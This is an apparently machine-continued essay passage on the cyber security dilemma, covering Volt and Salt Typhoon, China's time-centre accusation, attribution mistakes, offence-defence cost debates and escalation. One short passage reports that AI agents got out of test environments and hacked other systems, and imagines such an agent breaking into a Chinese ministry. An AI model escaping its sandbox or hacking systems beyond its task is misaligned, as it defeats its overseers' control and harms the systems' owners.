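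The diagrams and the control systems are harder to explain as spying. A spy could want a substation's plans for general intelligence about American industry, but maintaining access to water and power companies for five years would be a strange way to get it. A defensive intrusion, like the NSA's against Chinese hackers, is even less plausible, because American hackers do not work from water plants. So investigators could tell attack preparation from spying with some confidence in this case, which is unexpected given the third premise.

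It was unclear whether China planned to use Volt Typhoon's access. The United States prepared Nitro Zeus in Iranian networks for a war it hoped to avoid, and Volt Typhoon may be the Chinese equivalent. The agencies tied the threat to "a major crisis or conflict". Martin, in *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, writes that the American government saw no sign that China intended to activate its access. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, note that the United States accused Russia in 2018 of getting into energy, water and other infrastructure. As far as Lonergan and Poznansky could tell by early 2025, Russia had not used that access to attack the United States, even after it invaded Ukraine.

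Popular descriptions make the danger sound more immediate than CISA's account does. Martin writes that people have called such implants "digital booby traps", and Mike Waltz, shortly before becoming national security adviser, spoke of "cyber time bombs". A time bomb is already set to go off, whereas the hackers CISA described rarely used malicious software once inside and relied mainly on stolen passwords. It is alarming that they had collected passwords and information about network layouts, but somebody in China would still have to decide to use these and then do more work to carry out an attack.

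### Doubts about Volt Typhoon

Doubters have mostly disputed the claim that China was responsible. Microsoft and the American agencies described the hackers' methods in detail but published little about how they had traced the hackers to the Chinese state. A commentator in OODA Loop found the public evidence on this point noticeably light, and thought the reported behaviour fit both state espionage and preparation for disruption. Chinese scholars writing in China-US Focus also thought there was not enough evidence to show that a state was involved.

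China's official rebuttal, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), goes further and argues that the hackers were more likely criminals. Its analysts took the 29 malicious files that Microsoft and the Western governments had listed and looked them up on VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. They found 13 and connected them to five internet addresses, all of which also appeared in an American security company's report on Dark Power, a ransomware gang. The analysts also concluded that American agencies had invented a Chinese threat to get bigger budgets from Congress.

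The complaint about missing proof is fair, but the alternative explanation, that the ransom gang Dark Power was responsible, is weak. The analysts themselves say the five addresses had links to many other attacks, so the addresses do little to single out Dark Power. A ransom gang also has to tell its victims about the break-in to get paid, so hackers who stay silent for five years and keep refreshing their passwords are not after ransom.

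China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center cited research by three companies when it repeated the accusation of an American disinformation campaign that July. Two of the companies said the centre had misrepresented their work, according to Check Your Fact's *Beijing Claims ‘Volt Typhoon’ Is A US Disinformation Campaign* (2024).

Slayton, in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, observes that official claims about the attacker's advantage are often requests for money and authority, and that security companies profit from anxiety about hacking. She adds that people can sincerely believe a claim that also helps their budget. An agency that stands to gain may therefore interpret an intrusion as attack preparation rather than spying without making anything up.

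Some of the best evidence against China may have come from Chinese officials. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 linked the intrusions into ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the meeting was in Geneva and that the Americans were startled.

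A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The account comes from anonymous sources, at least some of them American. If the account is right, the remarks are evidence about the intruder's purpose as well as who was responsible, because an intruder that links its access to Taiwan is using that access as a threat.

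The time this took is a problem for anyone who hopes that careful investigation will prevent misreadings. Microsoft at first leaned towards spying, and the agencies did not publicly reject that reading until the next year, when the hackers had already been in some networks for half a decade. A government that found the same intruders during a crisis over Taiwan would have only days to work out their purpose.

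### Salt Typhoon

American officials and outside experts read another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, as spying. The hackers broke into some of the largest American telephone companies, including Verizon and AT&T. Lonergan and Poznansky call it a classic case of espionage on a breathtaking scale. According to reports they cite, the hackers reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who had just won the 2024 election.

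This reading rests mainly on what the hackers took. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) lists records of who called whom, subscriber profiles and data from the systems that companies use for lawful wiretaps. On a Lawfare podcast, host Eugenia Lostri cited a Wall Street Journal report of the same suspected breach of the wiretap systems. Such data is immediately useful to an intelligence service. It could, for instance, help China learn which of its agents the FBI was listening to.

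Who runs each operation also suggests its purpose. DomainTools ties Salt Typhoon to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, while Martin attributes Volt Typhoon to the cyber unit of the People's Liberation Army. An intelligence service normally wants secrets, while an army that may have to fight the United States has more reason to want to disable American power stations.

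Lonergan and Poznansky treat the two campaigns as fundamentally different threats and criticize politicians for confusing them. They are right about each campaign's apparent purpose but say less about what Salt Typhoon's access could do. An intruder deep in a telephone network may be able to disable equipment as well as copy data, and disrupted communications were what Microsoft feared from Volt Typhoon. Stolen call records are strong evidence that the intruder wanted to spy, but much weaker evidence that it would leave the network running during a war.

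A government could therefore judge the purpose correctly and still be in danger from the same access a year later. This much ambiguity is enough for Buchanan's argument. The confusion Lonergan and Poznansky complain about also suggests that good analysis may not reach the people who decide. When Waltz argued for a tougher response, he put those who steal data and those who plant "time bombs" in the same sentence, and his predecessor, Jake Sullivan, reasoned similarly.

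### China's National Time Service Center

In October 2025 China made an accusation much like the American one about Volt Typhoon. Its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*, the ministry accused the Americans of trying to preposition in a ground-based timing system so they could "disable and sabotage" it.

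A national clock can be a target because phone networks, power grids and financial systems need clocks that agree very precisely. RNT Foundation's *China accuses US of cyber breaches at national time centre* (2025) describes the ground-based system as 20,000 kilometres of fibre with 294 timing stations. The foundation thinks that an attack on a nation's timekeeping could disable enough systems to cause deaths. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry warned of harm to communications, finance and power supply. Cui's *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (2025) adds transport paralysis and failed space launches.

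China's national computer emergency team published technical findings, which appear in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. The team says the hackers began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the text-message service of a foreign brand of phone, which let them watch more than ten of the centre's employees and copy their contacts, messages, photos and locations. One of those phones belonged to a network administrator, and from it the hackers got a password for an office computer. They logged in to that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023 to explore the network.

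They then installed their own software and upgraded it in the spring of 2024. The emergency team counted 42 tools and sorted the main ones into those that keep access, those that build encrypted tunnels, and those that steal data. In June 2024 the hackers used them to copy data from a server that controls logins.

These findings fit spying better than sabotage. None of the three groups of tools is meant for destruction, and the emergency team itself described the aim as long-term infiltration and theft of secrets. The team also said that the NSA had attempted to attack the timing system, but its account describes no step that would have stopped or altered a clock. The evidence of attack preparation is thinner than the American evidence on Volt Typhoon, where investigators at least reported stolen diagrams of industrial equipment and entry into a control system.

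The NSA would have had ordinary reasons to spy there. The Record says the centre provides time for national security applications and compares it to the US Naval Observatory. A military planner would want to know how well Chinese forces could keep time if they lost their satellites. The same knowledge would help someone disable the backup timekeeping system, so even a full record of what the Americans copied might not show why they wanted it.

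The identity of the intruder is less certain than in the American cases. The emergency team found that the data-stealing program closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit. The resemblance is fair evidence of NSA involvement, though DanderSpritz leaked in 2017 and others could have imitated it. The Record found no supporting statements from China's allies or private companies. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the charge.

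Martin can use the difference between a Chinese intelligence service and the Chinese army as a clue to an intrusion's purpose. China would learn less about purpose from knowing for certain that the NSA was responsible. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA for most of the period in question, also commanded the U.S. military's hacking force at the time, so he was responsible for both spying and attack.

China repeated the accusation in August 2026, the day after American officials announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. The officials said Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the platforms against American infrastructure. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, rejected this. He brought up the time centre and accused the United States of prepositioning for "large-scale sabotage in the future", in the words of Global Times' *US statement lacks factual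 evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

The timing suggests that the case is useful to China as a counter-accusation, so it is hard to know whether Chinese leaders believe that the NSA was preparing sabotage or merely find the claim convenient. Chinese experts do distinguish spying from sabotage when they discuss other intruders. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes one who describes a group called NightEagle as mainly interested in stealing intelligence, citing the group's copying of emails from one organization for nearly a year.

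If the Chinese government's belief is sincere, the time centre case is a good example of what Buchanan fears. The published evidence is mostly of theft, but the government read the intrusion as preparation for sabotage because of what an attack on that network could do.

### Mistakes about who broke in

Officials can also go wrong by misjudging who the intruder is. In 1998 American investigators found an intrusion into military networks, a case they called Solar Sunrise. Top officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were starting a crippling attack. The intruders were in fact three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun.

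The officials misidentified the intruder and so misjudged the purpose of the intrusion. The United States was in a confrontation with Iraq at the time, so an Iraqi attack seemed plausible. Buchanan worries most about this kind of mistake, in which officials use an existing crisis to explain an intrusion before they have the evidence.

In Moonlight Maze, a large Russian operation against unclassified American networks in the late 1990s, officials had a better idea of whom they were facing, and the Russians were copying files. Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, nevertheless told Congress that the United States was "in the middle of a cyber war". Buchanan cites the remark to show that governments often think about espionage in military terms once it involves computers.

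Solar Sunrise is the better evidence of the two, because the defence official who told Congress about a cyber war may have chosen the phrase to hold its attention, as Slayton's point about budgets suggests. Both cases also date from a time when few people had investigated a foreign intrusion. Such investigation has since become a profession in governments and private companies, and investigators today would probably soon realise that a group of teenagers was not the Iraqi state.

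Modern investigators have more trouble with people who are only partly under a government's control. Kollars, in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, points out that a state may order an attack, encourage it or merely benefit from it. Her example is WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including hospital computers, and demanded payment. Investigators reportedly traced it to Lazarus Group, which has ties to North Korea, but that did not show how far the government had directed what looked like a crime for money.

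An intruder may now be an AI system with no government behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Suppose such an agent got into a Chinese ministry. Investigators might correctly trace it to an American company's computers and conclude that Washington was responsible, although no American official had chosen the target. The usual clues to purpose would mislead them too, because the files the agent copied would reflect whatever task it was pursuing. China would have good reason to doubt an American explanation, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could tell the same story.

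The Internet Governance Project describes several proposals for an international body that would investigate intrusions and name the culprit, and favours one without government members. Such a body could answer the Chinese complaint that accusers withhold their evidence, but it would be much less help in determining an intruder's purpose. An independent finding that the Chinese army was in an American port's network would not show whether the army meant to use its access for an attack.

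### How much evidence justifies alarm

A target that cannot be certain can still estimate probabilities. Suppose investigators find a foreign intruder in a port's network and, based on past experience, put the chance of attack preparation at 10 percent and the chance of spying at 90 percent (illustrative numbers). They then discover that the intruder has stolen an administrator's password. Spies and saboteurs do this equally often, so the chance of attack preparation stays at 10 percent.

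They then discover that the intruder copied diagrams of the controls for the port's cranes. Suppose saboteurs do this in 80 percent of cases and spies in 20 percent. Of 100 intrusions like this one, 10 are attack preparation, and 8 of those involve stolen diagrams. The other 90 are spying, and 18 of those involve stolen diagrams. Attack preparation accounts for 8 of the 26 cases with stolen diagrams, or about 31 percent, so spying is still more than twice as likely.

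Another clue of the same strength would raise the figure to 64 percent, but only if it were independent of the diagrams, and clues from a real intrusion seldom are independent of each other. Hackers who are already inside a water company will come across drawings of water equipment. The choice of victim and the stolen drawings are therefore partly the same evidence, and an agency that counts them separately will be too confident that the hackers are preparing an attack.

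The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Buchanan expects policymakers to be influenced by how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. Trust affects the starting figure, so a government that begins at 50 percent because it deeply distrusts its rival will reach 80 percent on the evidence of the same diagrams. Lindsay thinks hacking is so good for collecting intelligence that the ambiguity may be less dangerous than Buchanan suggests, which is in effect an argument for a low starting figure.

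The importance of the network matters when the government decides what to do. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, L the loss from ignoring a real threat, and p the chance that the threat is real. If the government acts, it wastes C whenever the intruder was only spying, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If it waits, its expected loss is p × L. Assuming that action would prevent the loss, the government should act when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

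p > C / (C + L).

The threshold is 25 percent if the loss is three times as large as the harm from a false alarm, and about 5 percent if it is twenty times as large.

| Chance of attack preparation | Loss is 3 times the cost of a false alarm (threshold 25%) | Loss is 20 times the cost (threshold about 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, with no useful evidence of purpose | Wait | Act |
| 31%, after the stolen diagrams | Act | Act |

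With the lower stakes, the government waits until it finds the diagrams, but with the higher stakes, it should act as soon as it finds the intruder. High stakes can thus justify alarm without any new evidence of the intruder's intent.

This strengthens Buchanan's argument. Buchanan writes mostly about misinterpretation, which better investigators might reduce, but the government in the example is right to act even though it correctly believes that the intruder is probably a spy. Better evidence could still reassure it. A finding a little more than twice as likely under spying as under attack preparation would lower the probability of attack preparation from 10 percent to below the 5 percent threshold.

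The threshold also depends on the action being considered. CISA advises victims of Volt Typhoon to disconnect the affected network from the internet if they can, and to reset every password. This is expensive and annoying, but it costs far less than a disabled port, so even a small chance of sabotage justifies it. A mistaken counterattack could start a war that the other side never wanted. If the harm from that mistake would be as large as the loss the government fears, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the stolen diagrams are no longer enough evidence to justify a counterattack.

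## Does the argument need peaceful motives and an advantage for offence?

Buchanan's fourth premise is that an intruder may mean no harm, while policymakers believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. The term "security dilemma" fits only if the intruder means no harm, because otherwise the target's fear is not a misunderstanding. The danger of escalation depends much less on peaceful motives, since a government can wrongly expect an attack from an intruder that came to steal as well as from one that acted out of fear. Believing that attackers have the advantage makes a government more afraid, but it could be afraid without that belief.

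### What a true security dilemma requires

Slayton objects that states hack for economic, political and military gain as well as for safety. How much this weakens Buchanan's argument depends on how strictly one defines a security dilemma. A strict definition, given by the political scientist Shiping Tang in a 2009 article, requires that no authority stand above the two states, that neither have malign intentions towards the other, and that the power they build up include some means of attack. If either state is malign, there can still be fear and an arms race, but Tang would not call it a security dilemma.

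Tang (2010) separates motives from intentions in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*. A state's motives are its goals, and its intentions are the ways it prefers to pursue them. All states want power, Tang writes, but malign states seek it by deliberately threatening others. A state can therefore have a defensive motive and a malign intention, and Tang refuses to excuse a conqueror who only wanted to feel safer. In the early Cold War, from about 1944 to 1948, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union steadily worsened. Tang calls this a classic spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign.

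Few of the best-known intrusions clearly pass this test.

| Intrusion | Apparent aim | Did the intruder mean to threaten or harm the target? | Could it belong to a security dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's entry into Chinese hackers' computers | Protect American networks | No | Yes, if China was not malign either |
| American implants in Iran for Nitro Zeus | Have an option ready for a war | Only if war came | Arguably |
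| Stuxnet | Prevent an Iranian bomb | Yes | No |
| American code in Russia's power grid | Warn Russia | Yes | No |
| Chinese industrial espionage | Economic and some military gain | It harmed companies, though not as a threat | No, where the aim was profit |

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a defensive motive with a hostile intention. Slayton notes, in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, that it was also an alternative to the bombing raid Israelis were calling for. Stuxnet was meant to break Iran's machines, so Iran would have been right to see the program as an attack.

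Even the NSA's operation, the best-documented defensive intrusion, is a doubtful example of the dilemma. The Chinese hackers the NSA watched were targeting American defence contractors. If they were seeking commercial or military advantage, the NSA was responding to a rival's ambition, and China was not simply a frightened state that the intrusion might frighten further.

### When the intruder has mixed motives

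An intruder can have a hostile motive without planning an attack. Suppose Chinese hackers break into an American turbine maker to copy its designs for a Chinese competitor. They are not acting out of fear, but they don't want to damage the company, because it will have newer designs worth stealing next year. If American officials recognise that the hackers are hostile but wrongly conclude that they are preparing sabotage, the mistake could lead to the same escalation as mistaking a peaceful intruder for an attacker.

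Buchanan's argument therefore still holds as a claim about misreading. But it no longer supports the more tragic claim that two states wanting only safety could end up in conflict, except in the rare cases where both do want only safety.

How a government should respond to an intrusion depends on the intruder's motives. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy China or Russia is to strengthen America's military advantages, communicate its resolve and weaken the rival economically and politically. Jervis warned that such firmness backfires when the rival is merely insecure. A state that hacks partly from greed and partly from fear calls for both firmness and reassurance, but a promise not to attack it is harder to believe when it is also being punished for theft.

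Tang suggests that a government can judge another state's present intentions by watching how that state treats third countries, or by signalling its own good intentions and seeing how the other state responds. Leaked documents offer some evidence of the first kind about China. Alexander Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that they appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. This is only weak evidence of hostile intentions, because armed forces rehearse many attacks that their governments never order.

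### Why an advantage for attackers would make the fear worse

A government that trusts its defences can remove an intruder, repair the weakness and expect to be safer afterwards. One that believes attackers nearly always get in will expect the next intruder to be better hidden. It will also expect to lose more by waiting, so a smaller chance of sabotage is enough to justify drastic action. Because defence looks hopeless, it may spend its money on hacking its rivals instead, which gives them more to fear.

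The belief that offence has the advantage can also become partly self-fulfilling. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, points out that agencies focused on attack keep software flaws secret to use them later. Their own country's power stations and hospitals may run the same software, with the same flaws left unfixed.

The danger may not rise steadily with the attacker's advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a modest arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. The model is about arms and war in general, though, and a state's hackers may behave differently.

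### Do attackers have the advantage?

Buchanan's book gives two main reasons for thinking that attackers have the advantage. Distance protects a network much less than it protects a country, and owners find it hard to fix old systems that the manufacturer no longer supports. Kello took Buchanan to accept, as most policymakers do, that offence has a notable advantage.

Slayton's policy brief explains the attacker's advantage as a race between an attacker searching a system for flaws to exploit and a defender trying to find and repair them first. A large system has so many flaws that the defender is unlikely to repair them all in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has a 99 percent chance of repairing each flaw before the attacker finds it. With 100 independent flaws, the chance of repairing every one in time is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. With 500, it is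 less than 1 percent.

However, the defender has some advantages in this race. It has full access to its own system, while the attacker sees only parts of it. Software makers can remove common errors before they sell a product, and a well-run organization can keep scanning and updating its systems. Slayton concludes that most successful attacks so far have resulted more from defenders' bad management and attackers' fairly simple goals than from anything inherent in computers.

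Slayton therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favours offence. The answer depends on who is attacking whom, what each side is trying to do and how well each manages complicated technology. Breaking into a careless company's email is easy, but getting into an isolated network in a hostile country and staying there is hard, and geography does protect the defender there.

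### What Stuxnet cost

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance? (Slayton, 2017)*, Slayton tested the common view by estimating the costs and benefits of Stuxnet. Each side's costs count, but so does what each side stands to gain, so the comparison is between

benefit of attacking − cost of attacking

and

benefit of defending − cost of defending.

Slayton (2017) reports in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, and that both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year.

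The attackers behind Stuxnet spent most of their money on intelligence. Engineers often pass on the knowledge needed to run industrial equipment by word of mouth, so the methods and settings Iran used to control pressure in its centrifuges were hard to steal by hacking alone. The attackers needed human spies, who are expensive and take great risks. Yet Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by less than three months, and Slayton judges it relatively ineffective.

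Slayton's own figures also allow a more favourable view of the operation. At $10 billion a year, three months of the programme are worth $2.5 billion. If a delay was worth even a third of that to the United States and Israel, an operation costing several hundred million dollars could have been worthwhile, despite costing perhaps ten times as much as the defence. This estimate is very rough, because the value of a programme differs from the value of delaying it. But it helps explain why expensive attacks still happen. Slayton similarly concludes that the owners of power stations should not relax just because attacking them is costly, since a determined enemy may be willing to pay.

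In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that offence-defence theory has done badly in empirical tests. Slayton replies that researchers also study unusual events, such as the Cuban missile crisis, because they matter. Stuxnet did what many states would like to do, and Russia has since used hacking to cause blackouts in Ukraine.

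Slayton also concedes that the analysis produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. One unusual case is enough to refute the claim that attack is always cheaper than defence, but it cannot establish that defence is generally cheaper.

### Hacking may help military defenders

An advantage for attackers in cyberspace would not necessarily give aggressors an advantage in war. Slayton cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that military offence is generally thought to rely more on command and control than defence does. An invading force has to coordinate ships, aircraft, fuel and troops over long distances, while soldiers in prepared positions may be able to keep fighting without working radios. If so, easy hacking would hurt invaders more than defenders and make the security dilemma milder.

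Gartzke's argument is persuasive for a simple invasion but depends on how the defender plans to fight. Nitro Zeus was meant to disable Iran's air defences, which have to share radar data quickly to work. Taiwan's defence might depend on American forces crossing the Pacific, so Chinese hackers who disrupted ports and communications would help the side that attacked first. Gartzke's point is best taken as another reason to judge the balance separately for each pair of adversaries.

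### How AI is changing the costs

AI can help both attackers and defenders, and it is hard to say which will gain more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one, and 48 claims about cyber conflict in general, and considers how AI might affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design their networks and can monitor them. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Even the existing balance is uncertain, since published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

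AI has begun to do some of the skilled work of breaking into computer systems. Martin reports that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates, used Anthropic's Claude model to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. This weakens part of Slayton's case, because skilled labour made up most of the cost of Stuxnet on both sides. A state with few experts may now be able to threaten one that it could not have threatened before.

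But a modern Stuxnet would still be expensive. An AI model might make it much cheaper to reach the edge of a plant's control system, but it could not read settings that the engineers know and have never written down. AI is therefore likely to make entering networks cheap before it does the same for precise physical damage.

Defenders can use the same models, with full access to their own code. In the race with 500 flaws, raising the chance of repairing each one in time from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the chance of repairing them all from less than 1 percent to about 61 percent. Small improvements in defence can therefore make a large difference if the owner can install the repairs. A utility with thirty-year-old controllers may learn about dozens of flaws and be unable to fix any of them.

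Reports of software flaws have reached record levels since June 2026, according to Martin, without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. That is mildly encouraging for defenders, but it is weak evidence about prepositioning, because a count of attacks does not include intruders who are quietly waiting.

### What policymakers believe

Buchanan's reply to Slayton, in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, avoids most of this debate. He agrees that the balance between offence and defence is best judged between pairs of adversaries, and he denies having claimed that offence has a general advantage, though both Slayton and Kello had read his book that way. His argument requires only that policymakers believe attackers have the advantage. He cites President Obama, senior military and intelligence leaders, and an analysis of Chinese doctrine as evidence that this belief is widespread.

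The belief that attackers have the advantage has persisted. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that attackers have historically had "significant structural advantages in cyberspace". In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe accepts that American leaders increasingly hold this view, but attributes it to exaggerated threats and a failure to distinguish spying and disruption from operations that degrade a system. Those operations take more skill, and Smythe thinks their costs favour the defender.

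Slayton grants that perceptions create the dilemma but asks where they come from. If agencies gain budgets and authority from the belief that attackers have the upper hand, and security companies gain customers from it, then some of the fear comes from domestic politics and business and would remain however well the rival behaved. Buchanan answers that competing companies often reach the same findings, and that university and civil society researchers have no profit motive. This defends the technical evidence about particular intrusions well, but it gives less support to officials' general belief in the attackers' advantage, which they could hold for bureaucratic reasons even if every forensic report were accurate.

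In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, expressed a similar fear about AI. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organizations could now find large numbers of flaws and complete complex attacks automatically, "drastically lowering the technical barriers and costs of launching cyberattacks". He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

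Slayton's caution applies to Chen too. His ministry is responsible for intelligence and would benefit from a larger threat, and his article also criticizes American export controls. But Western agencies have said much the same thing. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could reshape both attack and defence within months. Chen's article is good evidence that a senior Chinese official publicly associates American AI with cheaper attacks on China, but weaker evidence of how Chinese leaders would interpret a particular American intrusion.

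Some scholars would drop the offence-defence balance. Tang calls it a "theoretical hoax". In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete, and that the structure of international politics explains this better than offence-defence theory does. Tang and Rosato disagree about how common the dilemma is, but on either view Buchanan's argument would not need offence to have the advantage.

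In Jervis's theory, states that cannot tell attack from defence still face a dilemma when defence has the advantage, though a milder one. Most of the debate about whether offence or defence has the advantage in cyberspace concerns how hard it is to break in. A government that has just found an implant in its power grid has a simpler reason for fear, because the intruder is already inside. It has to worry about whether it can find any others and how quickly it could restore the electricity after an attack.

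## Does fear of an intrusion lead to escalation?

Buchanan's fifth premise, that fear of an intrusion will sometimes lead a government to escalate, is the most disputed part of his argument. The evidence so far supports the sceptics. For example, when American officials blamed Chinese hackers for a series of break-ins in 2026, they responded mainly with court orders and warnings. But almost all of the evidence comes from peacetime, and Buchanan worries most about an intrusion discovered during a crisis.

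### From a discovered intrusion to the use of force

Buchanan explained the mechanism in more detail in a later article with the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020). They imagine a crisis that starts with an incident such as a collision between two rivals' military aircraft. Each side may have been inside the other's networks for months or years. Both now expect spying and attacks, so their defenders search harder and find more. They can therefore discover an implant planted long before the collision while leaders are deciding whether to fight.

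The intruder can do little to calm the target. Admitting to the access would help the target remove it. A promise to use the access only for spying would be hard to believe, because the intruder could change its mind without any sign the target could detect.

Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why the target might then use force, by hacking or with ordinary weapons. The most obvious is military. If the implant is in a network that commands missiles or aircraft, the target may expect to lose the use of them once fighting starts. Its technicians could trace the intruder and clean the network, but the government may not have time to wait for them. The government could instead use the weapons while they still work, or attack the units that would carry out the hacking.

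A crisis also makes the worst explanation more believable, since the rival has just done something hostile. Officials may even take the implant as a sign that a conventional attack is coming. Network specialists, who treat many intrusions as routine, might not be present to put the discovery in proportion. Senior officials often understand hacking through military analogies. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, once described fairly low-level operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs".

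The remaining reason is emotion. Buchanan and Cunningham draw on the work of Rose McDermott, a political scientist who argues that fear tends to make people pessimistic and cautious, while anger makes them optimistic and willing to take risks. A leader who is afraid of an implant but not angry might therefore be more willing to negotiate. If McDermott is right, a leader who is angry about the intrusion is more dangerous, and Buchanan's emphasis on fear is slightly misplaced.

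Even a badly worried government might not use force. Buchanan and Cunningham compare four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | How leaders see the intrusion | What else influences them | Do they use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | Little, because the intrusion is reason enough | Yes |
| Deliberate escalation | A serious threat, but one they could tolerate | They already want a military advantage or a show of resolve | Yes |
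| "Bluster" | Not a serious threat | They expect little damage, or trust their own threats to deter an attack | No |
| Countervailing incentives | A serious threat | The dispute is not worth a war, or they would lose one | No |

Buchanan's dilemma covers only inadvertent escalation. In deliberate escalation, the government has other reasons to escalate and would otherwise have ignored the intrusion. An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, because in both a state finds an implant and then attacks.

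### Why sceptics expect restraint

If access is worth more for spying than for sabotage, as Lindsay argues, the intruder has a reason to hold back. In the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay argues that the target also has a reason to hold back. Buchanan assumes that high stakes make leaders more fearful and so more willing to escalate. Lindsay replies that a government that finds intruders throughout its military networks may have learned that it would do badly in a war, or that its rival cares more about the dispute than it had thought, and that either is a reason to make concessions.

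Discovering an intrusion may make a country more cautious, but this is most likely when the rival's advantage will last. A country cannot quickly match a rival that has twice as many ships, but it may be able to remove an implant or act before the rival uses it, so the discovery could also be a reason to hurry.

Lindsay also thinks that hacking gives rivals a way to compete without war. States often choose it because they want to avoid escalation, and they keep their operations below the level that would bring retaliation. Their targets have mostly cooperated by doing nothing, imposing sanctions or responding quietly. Lindsay cites the Cold War as a precedent. Each superpower spied aggressively on the other and learned what the other cared about. When the Soviet Union detected American intelligence operations against its nuclear forces, it learned more about its own disadvantages. Lindsay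 suggests that stability at more dangerous levels may require constant low-level conflict.

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, sees competition in cyberspace as an "intelligence contest", with different rules from a military one. A leader who feels pressure to act in a crisis but is wary of using force can order a cyber operation instead. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) gives an example from June 2019. After Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people, but let a disruption of Iranian computer systems go ahead. He correctly expected that Iran would not respond violently.

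The Iranian case is good evidence that hacking can replace bombing, but weaker evidence of how a government would react if it had just found foreign code in systems it might need the next day.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that hacking is a poor tool for escalation because operations depend on secrecy, run into technical problems, usually do limited damage and put intelligence at risk. In earlier work, which Healey and Jervis summarize, the two scholars also argued that a suitable cyber weapon may not be ready when a sudden crisis begins.

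These are good reasons to doubt that a state could keep escalating a conflict by hacking alone. But a state that fears what an intruder might do can respond with missiles, which have none of these problems. The Lonergans also consider escalation more plausible when a cyber operation seems to affect a state's ability to fight a war. Buchanan's scenario closely fits that exception, so he and the Lonergans disagree more about how often an intrusion would cause escalation than about whether it could.

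### How governments have responded

In the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan concedes that no state had ever launched a physical strike in response to a cyberattack. Healey and Jervis cite a statistical study by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, which found that rivals tend to respond only to lower-level incidents. Their responses usually aim to check the intrusion rather than overpower the other side.

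The American response to Chinese hacking in August 2026 fits this pattern. The Justice Department (2026) announced that it and the FBI had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group, employed by a company in Nanjing, had created and operated them. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy, the Senate and the Justice Department. *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that an FBI affidavit alleged hacking operations going back to 2018.

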